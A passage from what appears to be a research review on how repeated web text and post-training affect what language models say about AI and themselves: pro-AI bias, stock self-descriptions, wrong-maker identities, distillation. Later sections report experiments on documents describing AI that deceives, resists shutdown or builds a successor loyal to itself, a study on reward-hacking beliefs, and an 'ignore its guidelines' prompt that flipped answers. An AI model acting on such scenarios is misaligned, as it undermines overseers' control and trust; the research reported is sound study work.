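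The audits' measures of popularity also do not measure copying. Żatuchin used company size, and Monaco and colleagues used Google searches. Malthouse and colleagues counted press mentions but did not separate syndicated press releases from independent articles. Their figures for advertising spending are a poor guide to the text in a crawl, since Graf and colleagues found that crawls miss most banner adverts. Mozafari and colleagues did count occurrences in the training data, but they counted an occurrence in a copied product page the same as one in an original review.

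OLMo's public training data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could divide the text about each brand into near-duplicate seller pages and independently written pages, then check which better predicts OLMo's recommendations among brands with similar sales. This would still show only a correlation. Establishing a cause would require retraining the model without the copies, as Graf and colleagues did with their planted dialogues.

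## What models say about AI, and how far repeated text explains it

AI companies publish product pages and press releases, like other companies. A model trained on many copies of this text might overrate AI, or repeat the companies' claims about what AI is and how it behaves. Models tend to rate AI highly. They also describe themselves in stock phrases, and many sometimes claim to be a competitor's model. The stock phrases come mainly from post-training, but web text seems to contribute to models misidentifying themselves. Researchers have shown that text about AI can also change how a model behaves, but they used documents written for their experiment, not adverts.

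### How highly models rate AI

Language models often recommend AI when people ask what to study or invest in. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models 100 requests for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas, with web search off. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 when it appeared. It was in nearly every list of fields of study and startup ideas, 61 percent of career lists and 41 percent of investment lists.

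These lists don't show that the models are wrong, because no official source states how often AI should appear in them. The questions were also about what was best "right now" or "currently". Trabelsi and colleagues cite an anonymous study, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

To test for bias, the researchers compared 11 models' salary estimates with recorded salaries. They took 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor, half of them for AI jobs, and matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models estimated each job's salary from its title and a few other details. On average, they overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the matched jobs, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

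The job title alone had a similar effect. In 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles and left the other details unchanged. The pay estimate for a job was 10.2 percent higher with the AI title than with the other title, although recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.7 percent higher.

The records list the prevailing wage, the standard rate for an occupation in an area, rather than what the employer paid. If AI specialists' pay exceeds that rate by more than other workers' pay does, some of the apparent bias is accurate knowledge of the job market.

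Another test avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programs awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28 percent higher for AI programs than for matched computing programs. The gap was 15 percent among programs for which the models could see the previous year's figure. Because the comparison programs were also in computing, a general enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the result.

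Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes but test none. Training text may associate AI with growth and innovation. Developers usually tell a model that it is an AI assistant, and preference optimization may reward ambitious answers. Enthusiastic text written by models may also end up on the web and in later training data. Sales text could strengthen the association with growth, but so could news reports, investment research and the opinions of people who aren't selling anything.

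A model's assigned identity could affect what it says about AI even without repeated text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred their own maker to its competitors, and that this preference changed with the identity researchers gave them, even when that identity was false. The training text was the same under each identity. The study only compared AI companies, so it does not show that a model told it is an AI will overestimate AI salaries.

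Preference optimization is also a plausible cause, because it changed the brands that models picked in Parikh's tests. A researcher could narrow the causes by asking an open model the salary questions at every stage of its training. If the base model already overestimated AI salaries, web text would be the more likely source.

### Where "as an AI language model" comes from

Assistants often begin an answer about themselves with "As an AI language model". *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) looks for the source of this phrase by counting it in two pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets. The first pretraining dataset, The Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common on the web. The second, Dolma, is a later one from the Allen Institute for AI and includes some transcripts. One post-training dataset contains example answers, and the other contains preferred and rejected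 answers for preference optimization. The table gives occurrences of the phrase per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example answers | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase appears about 1,700 times in the example answers and about 730 times in Dolma. Dolma has 2.6 trillion tokens, about 4,000 times as much text as the example answers, so the phrase is roughly 9,500 times as frequent in the answers.

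Šekrst expected base models to pick up the phrase from chatbot transcripts on the web. To test this, Šekrst prompted copies of OLMo 2 1B saved at different points in training with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of each possible next word. The probability of "feelings" stayed close to zero throughout 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and ended at 0.1 percent. The probability of "access" was 96 percent, probably because people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". After training on the example answers, "feelings" rose to 25 percent and "access" fell to 24 percent.

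Open-ended answers changed in the same way. The base model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8 percent of its continuations, and the model trained on example answers did so in 31 percent. Most of the base model's references came in response to prompts for a story about a chatbot. The base model had apparently learned from web text how a chatbot character talks, and post-training made that the model's usual way of talking.

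This result seems at odds with Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, in which the amount of planted text predicted a base model's shift better than the text's share of the dataset did. Here, about twice as many copies had a far larger effect. This could be because post-training examples, unlike copies of a press release, put the phrase in the assistant's own reply and come last, so little later training can weaken what the model has learned.

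The model's statements about itself are also too unstable to count as beliefs in the sense this report uses. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 answers were no. With an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the share of answers in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 34 to 5 percent.

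The study covers only models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and its version of Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's training data. Newer web text may also contain the phrase more often. Hugging Face counted expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "as a large language model" and "delve", in successive releases of Common Crawl. Their combined frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. People also use some of these expressions, so the rise is only a rough sign that crawls contain more chatbot text.

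A small share of the post-training data can teach a model who made it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced what Tulu 3 had learned about its maker, the Allen Institute, to a few hundred prompts in a post-training set of about 940,000. The model also overgeneralized, crediting the institute with other companies' models.

### Why models give the wrong name

Without effective training of this kind, a model may name another developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on their identity, and 7 gave confused answers, most often by naming the wrong maker. In a well-known earlier case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed widely used training data that contained links to OpenAI. By the time of the study, Spark gave its correct name every time.

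Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models had made up their answers and were not copies of other models, because their writing differed from other models' in measures such as how often they used each part of speech. This is good evidence against simple rebranding, but it does not rule out distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because the new model could still differ in such measures.

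The forum post *Who do LLMs self identify as* describes a larger test from 2026, which collected 320 answers from each of 190 models to short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name for themselves at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its answers. Across all models, about 8 percent of answers gave a wrong name, so a few models account for much of the total. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude.

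If repeated text on the web caused these mistakes, models should most often claim to be the chatbot that people write about most. The forum post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* gives some support. It reports 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in OLMo 3's pretraining data and 65,831 of DeepSeek. The 32-billion-parameter base model, which had received no post-training, answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. It claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6 percent of answers and DeepSeek in 4.0 percent.

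The link is far from proportional, since ChatGPT has about 950 times as many mentions as DeepSeek, but the model claimed to be GPT only about six times as often as it claimed to be DeepSeek. Most of the 62.8 million mentions probably come from different documents, because OLMo 3's developers removed most duplicates from their web data. If the mentions did cause the model's answers, it was because people discuss ChatGPT so widely, not because any particular page was repeated.

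The researchers also found that a model can learn a name from answers that never mention it. They collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models, removed any answers that named a model or company, and trained OLMo 3's base model on the rest.

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Claims to be GPT | Claims to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human writers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
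| GPT-4o | 70.5% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not stated | 52.8% |

In the researchers' explanation, a base model learns from the web what Claude's writing looks like and that its author is called Claude. When post-training then teaches the model to write that way, the model also gives its own name as Claude. In line with this, Pythia, which trained on text from before ChatGPT, did not start claiming to be GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers, but the other base models did. Rewriting Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all the effect in two of three models. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

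A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, suggests that obvious features of style don't fully explain the name a model gives itself. It describes 36 training runs on answers in which one company's model imitated another's. Claims to be the model that wrote the answers rose by 17.7 percentage points compared with training on human answers, while claims to be the imitated model changed only slightly. A model can therefore sound more like Gemini and still call itself Claude, so something less visible than the imitated style must transmit the name.

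Distillation is therefore a plausible cause of wrong names, even if a developer removes every mention of the other company. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* discusses reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduces itself as Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot trained on millions of exchanges with Claude. But a wrong name alone is weak evidence of distillation, because OLMo 3's base model often claimed to be GPT before anyone had trained it on a particular chatbot's answers.

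Developers can also greatly reduce these errors from one version to the next. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirect questions designed to bring out a wrong identity. Kimi K2.5 misidentified itself in 61 percent of conversations, and Kimi K2.6 in 11 percent. The rate fell from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Web text probably changed much less between versions than these rates did. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer models more thoroughly on their identity, but did not confirm it.

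A model can adopt another model's name without adopting its opinions. After training on Claude's answers, one Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40 percent of the time. But in all five of its answers about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

### Documents about how AI behaves

Text about AI may have more serious effects than a wrong name. If much of the web describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, a model told that it is an AI assistant might predict that it should do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text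 plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. For one of these two models, the documents described AI systems that behaved as their developers intended (aligned behavior), and for the other, AI systems that did not (misaligned behavior).

The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents and tested whether the effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

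| Training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it spread to the other questions. The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not spread. This may be because ordinary text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so further examples add little.

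For each of the 2,671 situations, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the same choice. They varied the form, using news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries, but the documents were close to semantic duplicates. Each situation received about 2 million tokens, roughly twice as much as each product comparison in the experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. The result is some of the best evidence that many differently worded versions of one message can change a model's choices.

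Many of the documents about aligned AI describe a system that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. In *Negation Neglect*, training on documents that flagged a claim as false made models believe the claim. The documents about aligned AI may avoid this effect because they also show what the AI did instead, which gives the model a positive example to learn from.

The effect weakened but did not disappear after all four models received the same post-training on example answers and preferences. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. That 25-point gap is smaller than the 36-point gap between the base models, which had no such instruction. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI chose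 misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of their earlier order. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behavior may be easier to train out of it.

The timing of the documents also mattered. Adding about a tenth as many documents about aligned AI at the very end of pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, close to the 13.2 percent for documents spread throughout. Adverts in a crawl would not normally benefit from this timing, because developers tend to save high-quality text for the end and the quality filters described earlier remove most product pages.

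These tests are much simpler than real use. The models chose between two written options and took no actions, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that newer models receive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence from similar experiments as mixed. In some, the effects lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when researchers trained the model to reason, and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

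A model can also accept what documents say about AI without behaving accordingly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behavior. After this training, the model expressed the belief much more often, even when challenged in a debate. The researchers hoped the belief would stop reward hacking from leading to other misbehavior, but it did not. Giving the model the same message in its prompts during training worked better.

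### AI companies' own claims

None of these studies measures the effect of AI companies' marketing, because none separates it from other text about AI. The filter used by Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. It probably caught chatbot makers' product pages along with science fiction, news and research, so the fall in misalignment from 45 to 31 percent can't be attributed to any one of them. The 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT also come from every kind of page. Wettig and colleagues count product pages but don't separate chatbots from other products.

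AI companies' claims can reach a crawl through conversations with chatbots as well as through product pages. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* quotes a document from Dolma in which a ChatGPT user asks Claude why anyone should be interested in Claude. Claude replies that it "is designed with an emphasis on safety and transparency" and describes Anthropic's training methods. Half of the document is Claude's favorable description of itself.

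Halden depends on resellers to spread claims about its kettles, whereas a chatbot can write a new description of itself whenever someone asks, and some users publish the answers. The number of such pages would grow with the number of users, and deduplication would miss many of them because the wording varies. Hugging Face's phrase counts suggest that crawls contain more chatbot text than they used to, but they don't measure how much of it promotes AI products.

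To test whether repeated marketing claims about AI influence a model, a researcher could start with a claim that includes an exact figure. Suppose a company advertises that its software detects AI-written text with 99 percent accuracy, while independent tests find 80 percent. The researcher could count how often each figure occurs in an open dataset, ask a model trained on that dataset how accurate the software is, and then retrain the model without the company's text. The exact figure is useful because general optimism about AI might lead a model to guess too high, but is unlikely to make it repeatedly answer exactly 99 percent.
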